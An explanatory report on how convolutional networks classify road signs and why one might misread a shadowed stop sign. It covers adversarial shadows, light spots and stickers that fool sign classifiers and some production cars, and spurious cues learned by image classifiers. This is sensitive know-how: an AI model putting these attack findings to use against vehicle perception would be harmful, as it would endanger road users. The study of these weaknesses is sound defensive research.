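# Why a convolutional network misreads a stop sign in shadow, and how far the error can be explained

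## How a convolutional network turns a road sign into a label

A convolutional network is a neural network that slides small learned filters over an image, layer after layer, and then gives a score to each class on a fixed list. The design dates from work on handwritten characters in the 1980s and became standard in computer vision after 2012. It is also the predominant approach to recognising road signs, according to *The Outline of Deception* (2025), a study of attacks on sign classifiers. These networks classify some collections of sign photographs more accurately than people do. Yet a network may label a legible stop sign as a speed limit sign, apparently because a shadow lies across it. Whether the shadow caused the error, and how, depends on how the network turns the photograph into a label.

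### From pixels to channels

The sign classifier in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a paper on isolating the parts of a network that produce a decision, is small enough to follow from end to end. Its input is a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, represented as three grids of numbers, one each for the brightness of red, green and blue. It outputs one number for each of 43 classes of German road sign.

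The first layer holds 16 filters. A filter is a block of weights, here three pixels by three and three colours deep. The network places the block over one spot in the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness under it, adds up the 27 products together with a constant called the bias, and stores the sum. Then the block moves one pixel along. The sums from all positions form a grid called a channel, which shows where in the image the filter responds. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, write the operation in a form that comes to this for a single input grid:

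output(i, j) = σ( Σ W(m, n) · input(i + m, j + n) + b )

Here W is the filter, b is the bias, and the sum runs over the positions m, n inside the filter. The function σ is a simple non-linear one. In the small network it is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without a non-linear function, a stack of layers would reduce to one big weighted sum, no matter how many layers it had.

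Next, a pooling step replaces each two-by-two block of a channel with its average (many other networks keep the maximum), so a grid of 32 by 32 shrinks to 16 by 16. Pooling discards exact positions, which makes the network somewhat tolerant of small shifts. The second convolutional layer has 32 filters, each covering a small window in all 16 channels, so a filter can respond to combinations such as two edges meeting in a corner. After another round of pooling, each number in the resulting 8-by-8 grids depends on a patch of 10 by 10 pixels in the photograph. All 2,048 numbers in these grids then feed into each of 128 units, and all of those units feed into each of the 43 outputs. The whole network has about 273,000 weights, which is tiny by current standards but still far too many to read one by one.

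### An edge filter on a shadow

A simplified filter works on greyscale brightness, from 0 (black) to 10 (white). Each of its three rows holds the weights +1, 0, −1, and its bias is zero. It responds where the image is brighter on the left than on the right. In each patch below, the three rows of pixels are identical.

| Patch | Brightness in each row | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
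| Evenly lit white paint | 8, 8, 8 | 0 | 0 |
| White letter meeting red paint | 8, 8, 3 | 15 | 15 |
| White paint with a shadow starting at the right | 8, 8, 3 | 15 | 15 |
| White paint with a shadow ending at the left | 3, 8, 8 | −15 | 0 |

The channel's value is 3 × (8 − 3) = 15 at both the painted edge and one border of the shadow, so later layers cannot distinguish the two from this channel alone. The value is zero at the shadow's other border, though a mirror-image filter would detect it.

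Real shadows are often softer than this. If the light fades gradually, so that a row runs 8, 7, 6, the response drops to 6. Colour can also help distinguish a shadow from a painted edge. A shadow on white paint dims red, green and blue together, whereas the step from white paint to red keeps the red brightness high and cuts the other two, so a filter with opposite weights for red and green could separate the cases. *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012) reports that the network Pierre Sermanet and Yann LeCun entered in a 2011 sign-recognition competition discarded colour before classifying, so it could not use this difference, but it still labelled 98.31% of the test images correctly. Later layers may also tell shadow borders from painted ones by their surroundings, though this has to be tested by experiment for any given network.

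### Logits, softmax and the margin

The network's final raw scores are called logits. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. From here on, this report uses an invented example with two photographs and three classes instead of 43. One photograph shows a sharp, unshadowed stop sign. The other is the case image, the misread photograph under investigation, which shows a slightly blurred stop sign with a shadow across it.

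| | Stop | Yield | Speed limit | Stop minus speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp, unshadowed sign: logits | 7 | 3 | 2 | +5 |
| Sharp, unshadowed sign: probabilities | 98% | 2% | under 1% | |
| Case image: logits | 3 | 2 | 4 | −1 |
| Case image: probabilities | 24% | 9% | 67% | |

For the sharp sign, e⁷ is about 1,097 and the three powers add up to about 1,124, which gives 98%. Softmax always divides 100% among the classes on the list, whatever the photograph shows, so the 67% for "speed limit" is a relative score, not a measured chance of being right.

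The last column shows the margin, which is the logit of the true class minus the logit of a given wrong class. When the margin is negative, that wrong class has the higher score. The margin is more useful for an investigation than the probability, which hardly changes when one class is far ahead. If the speed-limit logit of the sharp sign rises from 2 to 4, the margin falls from 5 to 3, a large part of the way to an error, while the probability of "stop" only falls from 98% to 94%. The margin also leaves out the yield class, which plays no part in this confusion.

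Between the two photographs, the stop logit falls by four and the speed-limit logit rises by two, so the margin falls by six. The shadow may not account for all of this change, because the case image is also blurred.

### Training and the sign datasets

The network learns its filters from labelled images. Training starts from random weights, or from the weights of a network that has already learned to classify other photographs. For each image, a loss function measures how far the output is from the label. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. It is about 0.02 for the sharp stop sign and 1.4 for the case image. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Many thousands of these steps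 shape the filters. The label "stop" does not specify that the octagon and the letters are what make the sign a stop sign, so filters that respond to any other property that goes with the label can lower the loss just as well.

That makes the choice of images important. The 43-class network above learned from the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which Stallkamp and colleagues built from about ten hours of daytime video recorded on German roads in 2010. A car passing a sign produces a series of images of it, called a track. Stallkamp and colleagues kept 30 images per track so that slow approaches to stop signs would not add many near-identical images. The resulting set has 51,840 images of more than 1,700 physical signs. All images of one physical sign go into the same set, either training or test, because otherwise a network could raise its test score by memorizing particular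 signs.

In the 2011 competition, a committee of convolutional networks labelled 99.46% of the 12,630 test images correctly. The best human participant scored 99.22%, and the average one scored 98.84%. The Institut für Neuroinformatik in Bochum, which runs the benchmark, lists a later convolutional network at 99.71% on its leaderboard.

One diamond-shaped right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the committee's few errors. The networks misread about half the frames in that sign's track, the ones so overexposed that its yellow centre had mostly vanished. People seldom have trouble with this sign because its shape is unique. Frames in a track also differ in distance and sharpness, but the pattern strongly suggests that light caused the errors. Speed-limit signs make up a third of the images in the data. Stallkamp and colleagues blame this imbalance for the errors of a much simpler classifier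 in their comparison, which tended to label other round signs, and some signs with unique shapes, as speed limits.

An American counterpart, *The LISA Traffic Sign Dataset* from the University of California, San Diego, has 7,855 annotated signs of 47 types in 6,610 video frames, some in colour and some in greyscale. A stop sign looks much the same in both countries, but a speed limit sign is a red-rimmed disc in Germany and a white rectangle in the United States, so a German network that makes the error in the example confuses two signs that look more alike than their American equivalents.

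Neither dataset records shadows, so anyone counting the shadowed stop signs a network trained on has to go through the pictures. The annotations of the Institut für Neuroinformatik give the image size, the position of the sign and its class. The UCSD annotations also record whether the sign is partly hidden and whether it stands on a side road.

Networks also tend to score lower on datasets they weren't trained on. In *Synset Signset Germany* (2025), a classifier trained on GTSRB scored 99.9% on GTSRB's own test images, between 87% and 90% on two versions of a computer-generated set of the same signs, and 77.1% on another artificial set. Artificial images differ from photographs in many ways, so some of that drop is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on roads. A small test on real photographs gave a worse result. In *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver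 Safety System*, Qureshi, Hassan and colleagues (2026) expanded a set of 359 pictures of Pakistani signs to 3,764 by blurring, tilting and recolouring them. Their network scored 92.6% on test images from the expanded set, but classified only 34 out of 58 correctly when tested on photographs they had taken themselves. Using a larger, better balanced set with more changes of brightness brought accuracy on local real-world images to 93.1%.

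### From camera to label in a vehicle

A car's camera captures whole street scenes many times a second. Usually, a detector finds the signs in each frame, a classifier names each one, and tracking links sightings of the same sign across frames. This approach has changed little since *Vision-Based Traffic Sign Detection and Analysis for Intelligent Driver Assistance Systems* (2012), the survey by Møgelmose, Trivedi and Moeslund that introduced LISA.

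Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, describe a recent version that they used on a 55-minute drive. Their detector runs on every third frame. The program widens each box the detector finds by 20% of its size on every side, cuts out that region, scales it to 224 by 224 pixels and passes it to ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. The classifier's input therefore includes some of the sign's surroundings. The program then takes a vote over the last five classified frames of the same sign. It locks a label that has at least three votes and an average softmax score above 60%. A different label can replace the locked one only if it has three votes and an average score at least five points higher. On night-time video from Indian roads, this voting and locking raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%.

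Voting across frames removes errors that come and go. But a shadow may stay on the sign for the whole approach, and the 67% confidence in the case image is above the threshold. Three such frames out of five would set the label to "speed limit", and the car would need several frames with confident "stop" readings to change it back.

Scores from still images overstate what such systems achieve on the road. An earlier team had picked still images from video, leaving out frames with severe glare or motion blur. When Mishra and colleagues ran three existing sign readers on the full video, detection scores fell by 20 to 30 percentage points.

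### Where transformers have taken over

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and uses an operation called self-attention to relate every patch to every other from the first layer on. A convolutional network needs many layers to relate distant parts of the image. Le, Le and Vo explain in *A Hardware-Aware Comprehensive Study of Edge Vision Deployment* (2026) that transformers are more accurate than convolutional networks of equal size on many standard tests. However, the computation needed for self-attention grows with the square of the number of patches, so doubling an image's width and height gives four times the patches and sixteen times the comparisons.

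That computing load keeps convolution in use on small devices. Mishra and colleagues name the Mobileye EyeQ6 Lite as typical of the cheap chips that read signs in production cars. It has less than a tenth of their own test board's nominal computing power, and even for that board they compared only convolutional classifiers. Qureshi and colleagues likewise chose a small convolutional network, MobileNetV3-small, to classify the signs their detector finds. The gap is narrowing, though. Le and colleagues cite a slimmed-down transformer that runs as fast as an older MobileNet on a phone and is more accurate.

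Convolutional networks and transformers are both now standard in sign recognition research, according to Zhao and colleagues. Transformers dominate in models that combine images with text. Three such models in their benchmark, CLIP, BLIP and BLIP-2, all process the image with a vision transformer. CLIP did well on rare signs and on datasets from regions left out of its sign training. Newer convolutional networks have borrowed from transformers, and with larger filters and updated training they recovered much of the transformers' advantage, according to *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026). Hybrid networks alternate the two kinds of layer.

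### Three places to look for a cause

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) sorts methods for explaining a model's output by whether they examine input features, components of the network or training data. Investigators can look for the cause of the misread stop sign in all three. In the image, the possible causes are the shadow, the blur and any background included in the crop. In the network, investigators would look for the channels that lowered the stop logit by four points and raised the speed-limit logit by two, which is hard because a single channel often responds to several unrelated things. In the training data, they would look for the images that gave those channels their weights.

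These explanations are compatible. A shadow can change the label only through the channels, and the channels respond as they do because of the training images. Perhaps the speed-limit signs in the training set stood in the shade of trees more often than the stop signs did. A dark band across a sign would then have been weak but real evidence for "speed limit", and the network would have lowered its training loss by learning that association, which would also cause its error on the case image.

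## What tests show about shadows and misread signs

A shadow alone can make a sign classifier fail. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated this in *Shadows can be Dangerous*, using an extreme test in which a program searched for a harmful shadow for each image. Their results make the shadow a plausible cause of the error in the case image, but they don't show how often the shadow of a tree or a lamp post causes such an error. Tests with unselected shadows suggest a much lower rate.

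### How much light a shadow takes away

To add a shadow to a photograph, Zhong and colleagues convert its red, green and blue values into the LAB colour space, which describes each pixel by a lightness L and two colour values, A and B. Inside the shadowed part of the sign they multiply L by a coefficient k and leave A and B alone:

L(shadowed) = k · L(original), with k between 0 and 1

A small k means a dark shadow. Suppose a stop sign has white letters with a lightness of 90 (out of 100) on red paint with a lightness of 40. A shadow with a k of 0.43 lowers these values to about 39 and 17. The step between letter and background shrinks from 50 to about 22, which makes the letters' edges fainter. An edge filter responds to this change and also to the shadow's border, which creates a new step of 51 wherever it crosses a letter, slightly larger than the original step between letter and background.

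The value 0.43 comes from Zhong and colleagues' comparison of shaded and sunlit areas in 400 photographs from the SBU Shadow dataset. On average, lightness in the shade was 0.43 times lightness in the sun, while the ratios for A and B were 0.99 and 0.90. The assumption that shadows don't change colour is therefore nearly right for A and about a tenth off for B. The lightness coefficient varies a lot with the light source, the material and the camera. The model also gives every shadow a sharp border and uniform darkness, which fits the shadow of a nearby board better than the soft shade of a tree.

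### Shadows picked to cause errors

The tests targeted two convolutional networks with a design that earlier researchers had used in experiments with stickers on signs. One was trained on the 16 most common classes in LISA, the other on all 43 classes in GTSRB. Without added shadows, they labelled 99.63% and 99.00% of the test images correctly. For each image, a program tried one triangular shadow after another, guided by the network's score for the true class, until the label changed or the attempts ran out.

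| Coefficient k | LISA images misread | GTSRB images misread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (very dark) | 100% | 97.37% |
| 0.30 | 99.73% | 95.14% |
| 0.43 (average real shadow) | 98.23% | 90.47% |
| 0.55 | 93.18% | 84.25% |
| 0.70 (faint) | 72.71% | 66.73% |

A well-placed shadow that removed only 30% of the lightness changed the label of two thirds of the German signs. With shadows of average darkness, the program averaged 91 tries per successful image on LISA and 127 on GTSRB. It would have needed only a handful of tries if almost any triangular shadow had worked. This suggests that most shadows of this darkness don't change the label, but the evidence is weak because a few difficult images can raise an average.

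Two other choices make the percentages less informative about the case image. Zhong and colleagues removed every image in which the sign's average lightness was below a fixed level, because some signs in both datasets were very dark or already in shadow. This makes sense for an experiment on added shadows, but it excludes the photographs most like the case image. They also report only one figure for each dataset, with no separate rate for stop signs.

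The search could not reliably make the network choose a particular wrong label. Zhong and colleagues think this is because a shadow can change an image in only a few ways. The wrong label therefore depends mostly on the network and the sign.

### Real signs and a moving sun

Outdoors, Zhong and colleagues used cardboard to cast a chosen shadow on an American "speed limit 25" sign, then filmed the sign while moving toward it. The network misread all 220 frames, labelling 95.91% of them "speed limit 35". Voting across frames would not have helped, because the program that Mishra and colleagues ran in a car would have output 35 almost at once if the scores were high enough.

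But the test conditions made it easier for the shadow to cause a misreading. The researchers drew the box around the sign by hand in every frame, so the test left out the detector, which might have missed the sign or cropped it differently. The shadow also needs a single strong light source and fades under several lights or an overcast sky.

For an indoor test, the researchers lit four speed limit signs with a flashlight in a dark stairwell and filmed 100 frames of each. The network misread every frame of the 25, 30 and 45 signs and 95% of the frames of the 35 sign. It mostly read the 25 and 30 signs as 35 and the 35 sign as 30, and these signs differ by only a digit or two. But it usually labelled the 45 sign "signal ahead", which is a yellow diamond. A shadow can evidently make the network mistake a sign for one with a different shape and colour, as the error in the case image would require.

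None of these physical tests used a stop sign, and there is some evidence that stop signs are hard to turn into speed limits. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) projected infrared patterns onto signs to try to cause specific wrong labels. The hardest change was from a stop sign to any speed limit sign, probably because the two look so different. Infrared patterns aren't shadows, so this result only suggests that the error in the example is less typical than confusing speed limits of 25 and 35.

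Natural shadows also move. Zhong and colleagues simulated this on images of eight German speed limit signs facing south at 45 degrees latitude, with a board fixed one metre in front of each. They calculated where the shadow would fall for every second from 8:25 to 8:35 a.m. The network read a "speed limit 30" sign correctly until 8:28:07, then as 80 for two minutes, then as 20 for 45 seconds, and correctly again after 8:30:52. It misread all eight signs at some point, for dozens of seconds to several minutes.

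If an investigator photographs a misread sign again five minutes later, the network may label it correctly even if the shadow caused the error, because the shadow has since moved. But the shadow hardly moves in the seconds a car takes to pass the sign.

### Whole approaches and other networks

The 30-frame tracks in GTSRB allow a harder test, in which one shadow has to make the network misread the sign in most frames as the car approaches. In *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025) searched for a single shadow per track, with the same shape and darkness in every frame. Their network labelled 97.3% of the unaltered test frames correctly.

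| Frames misread, out of 30 | Tracks, triangular shadow | Tracks, four-sided shadow |
|---|---|---|
| At least 17 | 84.2% | 87.5% |
| At least 27 | 64.2% | 68.3% |
| At least 29 | 52.3% | 56.9% |

MohajerAnsari and colleagues searched for shadows that would both cause a misreading and shift the attention pattern of another network, a vision transformer. When they dropped the second goal, the figures in the bottom row fell to 40.4% and 45.5%. They ran all of these tests on image files. They cut out each sign, scaled it to a fixed size, and then enlarged the shadow from frame to frame, whereas a real shadow lying on a sign would keep its size relative to the sign. The results still make it plausible that a shadow can defeat voting, but the percentages may not hold on real roads.

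Shadows designed to mislead one network can also mislead others. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé (2026) made shadows to fool one fixed network per dataset, then tested them on four networks that they hadn't used to make the shadows. On GTSRB, accuracy fell from 96% to 61% and 57% for two convolutional networks, and from 99% to 71% and 68% for two transformers. On LISA, all four ended up between 58% and 62%.

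These losses are large, but well below the 90% failure rate that Zhong and colleagues got on the network they targeted. The comparison is rough because the shadows may have differed in darkness. Part of the weakness seems to be shared by networks trained on the same pictures, and part seems specific to each network. An investigator therefore can't rule out the shadow as the cause just because a second classifier reads the case image correctly.

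In the same experiments, the team also tried a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its three-by-three neighbourhood. The filter tends to soften edges, so the results are relevant to the blur in the case image. Filtering lowered the two convolutional networks' accuracy by about 5 points on unshadowed German signs and about 13 points on shadowed ones. On American signs, accuracy fell by at most 1 point without a shadow and by 8 to 9 points with one.

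A median filter only roughly approximates the blur in a photograph, but the pattern suggests that softened edges impair recognition more when a shadow is present. This is plausibly because the shadow has already removed most of the margin by which the network favors the correct label, so a small further loss is enough to change it. If so, the misreading in the case image might have required both the shadow and the blur.

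The design of the network matters too. Khan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Traffic Sign Recognition Under Visual Perturbations*, tested several classifiers on images with digital shadows, patches of light and simulated obstructions. Convolutional networks with a spatial transformer, a module that learns to shift, rotate or rescale the image before classification, were the most robust, especially to changes in lighting. Zhong and colleagues also made their networks more resistant by retraining them on images with random shadows.

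### Bright patches and darkness

The lit gaps in a shadow can also cause a misreading. Hsiao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Light Can Also be Dangerous*, searched for circles of light that would change the label a network gives a sign. They built a separate simulator because the shadow model can't reproduce how light reflects off black lettering and changes the saturation of red paint.

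After 120 tries per image, the search succeeded on 61% to 65% of daytime signs for two GTSRB networks and on 73% to 82% for two LISA networks. For dark images, the rates were 93% to 94% on GTSRB and 87% to 99% on LISA. Hsiao and colleagues attribute the increase on GTSRB to its lack of night-time training images, and they say LISA, which has many, shows no such trend. Their figures support the claim about LISA for one network, where the success rate was 5 points higher in the dark, but not for the other, where it was 26 points higher.

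Hsiao and colleagues then tested four working signs on their campus, using reflected sunlight by day and a flashlight at night. The classifier misread all four in both conditions. They argue that headlights or sunlight reflected from a building could cause the same error by accident. That's possible, but they chose the position of the light in every test.

In *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, Mishra and Lone (2025) trained three classifiers on Indian daytime pictures of eight classes of sign. They then tested them on real night-time photographs of the same classes, in which nobody had chosen the lighting to defeat a network. The classifiers got 72%, 72% and 84% of the signs right. Adding an equal number of night images to the training set raised accuracy to 93%, 94% and 89%. Poor light alone therefore causes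 many errors in a network trained only on daytime images, and suitable training images remove much of the problem.

Those figures are for signs that people had already located and boxed. Finding signs in the dark is harder still. Two of the systems scored 5 to 6 out of 100 on a standard detection measure when trained on daytime images alone, and 92 to 94 when night images were included. Mishra and colleagues saw the same imbalance in their driving tests. In dark rural scenes their detector was the weak point, while their classifier was reliable once a sign had been found.

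A shadow puts the difficulty in a different place. Many classifiers adjust each image for overall brightness before processing it, for instance by dividing every pixel by the image's total magnitude, written ‖x‖ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values). If darkness multiplies every pixel by the same k, the adjustment cancels it:

(k · x) / ‖k · x‖ = x / ‖x‖

When k applies to only half of the sign, it no longer cancels, and the shadow's border stays in the image. A sign at dusk can therefore be easier to classify than a brighter one with a shadow across it.

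### Shadows that nobody chose

The best evidence on shadows that weren't designed to fool a network comes from simulations. In *CURE-TSR*, Temel, Kwon and colleagues (2017) darkened vertical stripes across images of 14 types of sign, including stop signs. They used five levels of darkness, with 3,334 test images at each level. They had trained their classifiers, including a small convolutional network, only on unaltered photographs. Accuracy declined slightly as the stripes got darker.

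Blur lowered accuracy far more than darkening did. At the highest level, both kinds of blur tested lowered every classifier's accuracy by at least 27%. Darkening the whole image lowered it by a few percent at most, which Temel and colleagues attribute to the brightness adjustment. The case image is only slightly blurred, and the losses grew fairly steadily with the strength of the blur, so blur would have affected it less than that. Even so, these results suggest that the shadow may be a less likely cause of the misreading than the blur.

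*Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions* (Temel, Chen and AlRegib, 2019) used Belgian street video to test two systems that had to find the signs as well as name them. Shadow stripes lowered performance by about 16%, the smallest loss among twelve conditions. Overexposure and video compression errors each lowered it by more than 80%.

This second result deserves less weight than the first. The two systems found on average only 18% of the signs in unaltered video, so the stripes could not lower that rate by much, and the training videos included striped ones. Temel and colleagues also call the stripes a simple pattern, which they used because realistic shadows are hard to generate.

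The stripes were fairly opaque, however, with an opacity of 60% at the second-highest level. If they were black, they let through about 40% of the original brightness, close to the 0.43 that Zhong and colleagues measured in real shadows. Darkness can hardly explain why the stripes reduced accuracy only slightly while the chosen triangles changed nearly every label. Position is the likelier explanation, since the search put each triangle where it would most disrupt the classification of that image.

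A natural shadow is somewhere between these cases, because it is less regular than a set of stripes and no one has optimized it. None of these experiments counted errors on real signs under shadows that fell by chance. Researchers also don't always agree on which standard datasets contain shadowed signs. When Temel and colleagues looked through existing datasets for difficult conditions in 2019, they listed shadows for LISA but not for GTSRB, whereas Zhong and colleagues found shadowed signs in both.

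### What happens in cars on sale

The classifiers in all these experiments are research models. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four car models from 2023 or 2024, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The study used printed stickers designed to stop a system from recognizing a sign, and did not test shadows. The tests used a stop sign and a 25 mph sign, and took place at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limits.

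The stickers came from three earlier studies, where they worked an average of 51.6% of the time against research models other than the ones they were designed on. On the cars, 28 of 30 combinations of sticker, sign and vehicle failed in all three runs. The other two, both with the stop sign and on the same car, worked every time. So success against research models poorly predicted success against commercial systems, and one popular car was more vulnerable to two of the stickers than the research models had been.

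Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate looks high because it includes all sales of five brands, although they tested only one model from each of four, and it depends on every car of a brand reading signs the same way.

Shadows could make these cars misread signs more or less often than stickers do, and only a test would show which. Staged experiments also can't establish whether a car has ever run a stop sign because of a shadow. That would take an accident investigation with access to the camera's recorded frames.

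The car tests also showed that some cars keep responding to a sign after it is hidden, which research on single images had missed. Wang and colleagues parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still behaved as if the sign were there. Ordinary tracking keeps a sign for about three seconds at most, but these three cars stored the sign's type and position until they had passed the spot.

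With such a memory, a car that gets one clear view of the stop sign early in the approach may keep that reading even if a shadow covers the sign later, for example from a passing truck. A shadow that covers the sign for the whole approach prevents that early clear view.

The memory can also preserve a mistake. Wang and colleagues reason that a false sign needs to fool the system only once to be stored, while hiding a real sign has to work whenever the system might detect it. Misreading a stop sign as a speed limit both hides the real sign and adds a false one. The driver gets no stop warning before the junction. The cars in the test displayed a new speed limit only after passing the sign, so the false limit would appear when the car was already past the point where it should have stopped.

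## Documented cases of classifiers using irrelevant cues

A shadow can make a network misread a stop sign in two ways. The network may have learned to associate shadows with speed-limit signs. The shadow is then a spurious cue, an image property that correlates with a class in the training data but does not determine membership in it. Or the training data may have contained too few shadowed signs for the network to learn to classify them, in which case the shadow is an unfamiliar disturbance that only obscures the evidence for "stop".

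*Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) gives definitions that help to separate spurious features from disturbances. A property is correlated with a class if it often appears with the class but also appears without it. It becomes spurious when the classifier learns to treat it as evidence of the class. It is harmful if it alone can trigger the label in a picture that shows no member of the class. A disturbance, at least in the simplest case, lowers the score of the true class without favouring any particular wrong one.

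### Snow behind the wolves

In the best-known case, described in *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro and colleagues (2016) deliberately built a bad classifier to test whether people could spot it. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They ran these through Inception, a convolutional network that Google had already trained on other pictures, and fitted a simple linear classifier to the output of its first pooling layer. That early layer mostly detects edges and colours, which probably made snow much easier to learn than an animal's build. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

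Ribeiro and colleagues showed 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course ten predictions from a classifier that labeled pictures as wolves or huskies. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a wolf without snow and a husky with snow. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw which parts of each picture had influenced the prediction, three trusted the classifier and 25 mentioned snow.

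The evidence that the classifier used snow comes from the choice of training pictures and the pattern of its answers, not from adding snow to a photograph or removing it. The pictures were chosen so that the classifier would learn this cue. The case shows that a classifier can learn a background and that trained people can overlook this, but not how often it happens by accident.

### A photographer's tag on the horses

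*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an accidental case in PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. It presents heatmaps for a classifier that recognised horses well. For some pictures, the heatmap was brightest in the lower left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, which nobody had noticed when the collection became a benchmark.

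This classifier used Fisher vectors rather than a convolutional network, although people often cite the case in discussions of neural networks. This older technique summarises hand-designed descriptions of small image patches and passes the summary to a linear classifier. It also summarises several areas of the image separately, so the classifier can easily learn to rely on something that always appears in the same corner.

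Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. When they cut the tag out of a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a photograph of a sports car, it labelled the picture "horse". These edits are better evidence than the heatmap, whose interpretation in this case was challenged in 2026. They show that the classifier had learned to use the tag and that this caused errors on the pictures tested. The loss of accuracy across the whole horse class must be limited, because four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag. For many of those, the classifier used hurdles and other parts of the show-jumping scene.

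The same team compared it with a convolutional network that had first been trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Removing the tag barely changed this network's output, but the network had learned a different spurious cue. A program had made the training pictures square by repeating the border pixels to fill the missing strips. In aeroplane pictures this usually produced plain blue strips, which the network used as evidence for "aeroplane". Filling the strips in another way strongly affected its output. The researchers missed this cue when they looked through the heatmaps by hand, and found it only after a program grouped similar heatmaps together.

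### The hospital in the X-ray

The most thoroughly tested cases are convolutional networks that read chest X-rays. In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a network scores a random X-ray with pneumonia higher than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

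A network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. Its AUC was only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. It did better on the mixed set because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of the NIH ones, so recognising the hospital was a good way to sort the images. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking patients only by hospital gives an AUC of 0.861. Because this ranking has only two levels, its AUC is the average of two shares. About 92% of the pneumonia X-rays in the mixed test set came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the others came from the NIH, which gives 0.86.

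A separate network identified 99.95% of the NIH images as coming from the NIH. The metal tokens that technicians put on patients to mark left or right were especially informative. Erasing the tokens would not have prevented the network from identifying the hospital, because when Zech and colleagues divided each image into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

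To test whether the pneumonia networks used this, the team built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was the same in every set, but the cases were divided differently between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | AUC, same two sources | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
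| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

As the difference in pneumonia rates between the training hospitals grew, the network did better on X-rays from those hospitals and worse on X-rays from Indiana. The improvement is well established, but the decline is less certain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia and the margins of error are wide. Still, changing only how pneumonia was split between the hospitals produced a performance gap that was absent in the balanced set, which is strong evidence that the network learned an irrelevant cue.

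Early networks for detecting COVID-19 could rely on irrelevant cues even more easily, since their positive and negative X-rays often came from entirely different collections. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and found that the networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. Heatmaps often highlighted the left and right markers, so the team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image.

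The swap lowered the log odds of COVID-19 by 5.63 in the positive image and raised them by 13.85 in the negative one. A rise of 13.85 multiplies the odds by about a million. For a network that answers yes or no, the log odds are the logit. As a control, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None had as large an effect in the positive image, and only four did in the negative one. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to be in the positive collection, also raised its score. The researchers edited very few images, but their experiment included a control, which the horse case lacks.

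How a collection is assembled affects which irrelevant cues a classifier can use. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports a later check of COVID-19 X-ray collections. Its detector networks could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early open collection made by computer scientists, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Those three may still contain other cues. One of them supplied positive images for DeGrave and colleagues' second training set, and the networks trained on that set also did badly on images from elsewhere.

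### Animals in new places

The opening illustration of *Recognition in Terra Incognita* by Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) shows three pictures labelled by a commercial tagging service. The service listed "cow" first for cows on a pasture, but left it out of its top five labels for a cow on a beach and another by the water. These pictures are anecdotal, but the paper's measurements come from camera traps, fixed cameras in the American Southwest that take a picture when an animal sets them off.

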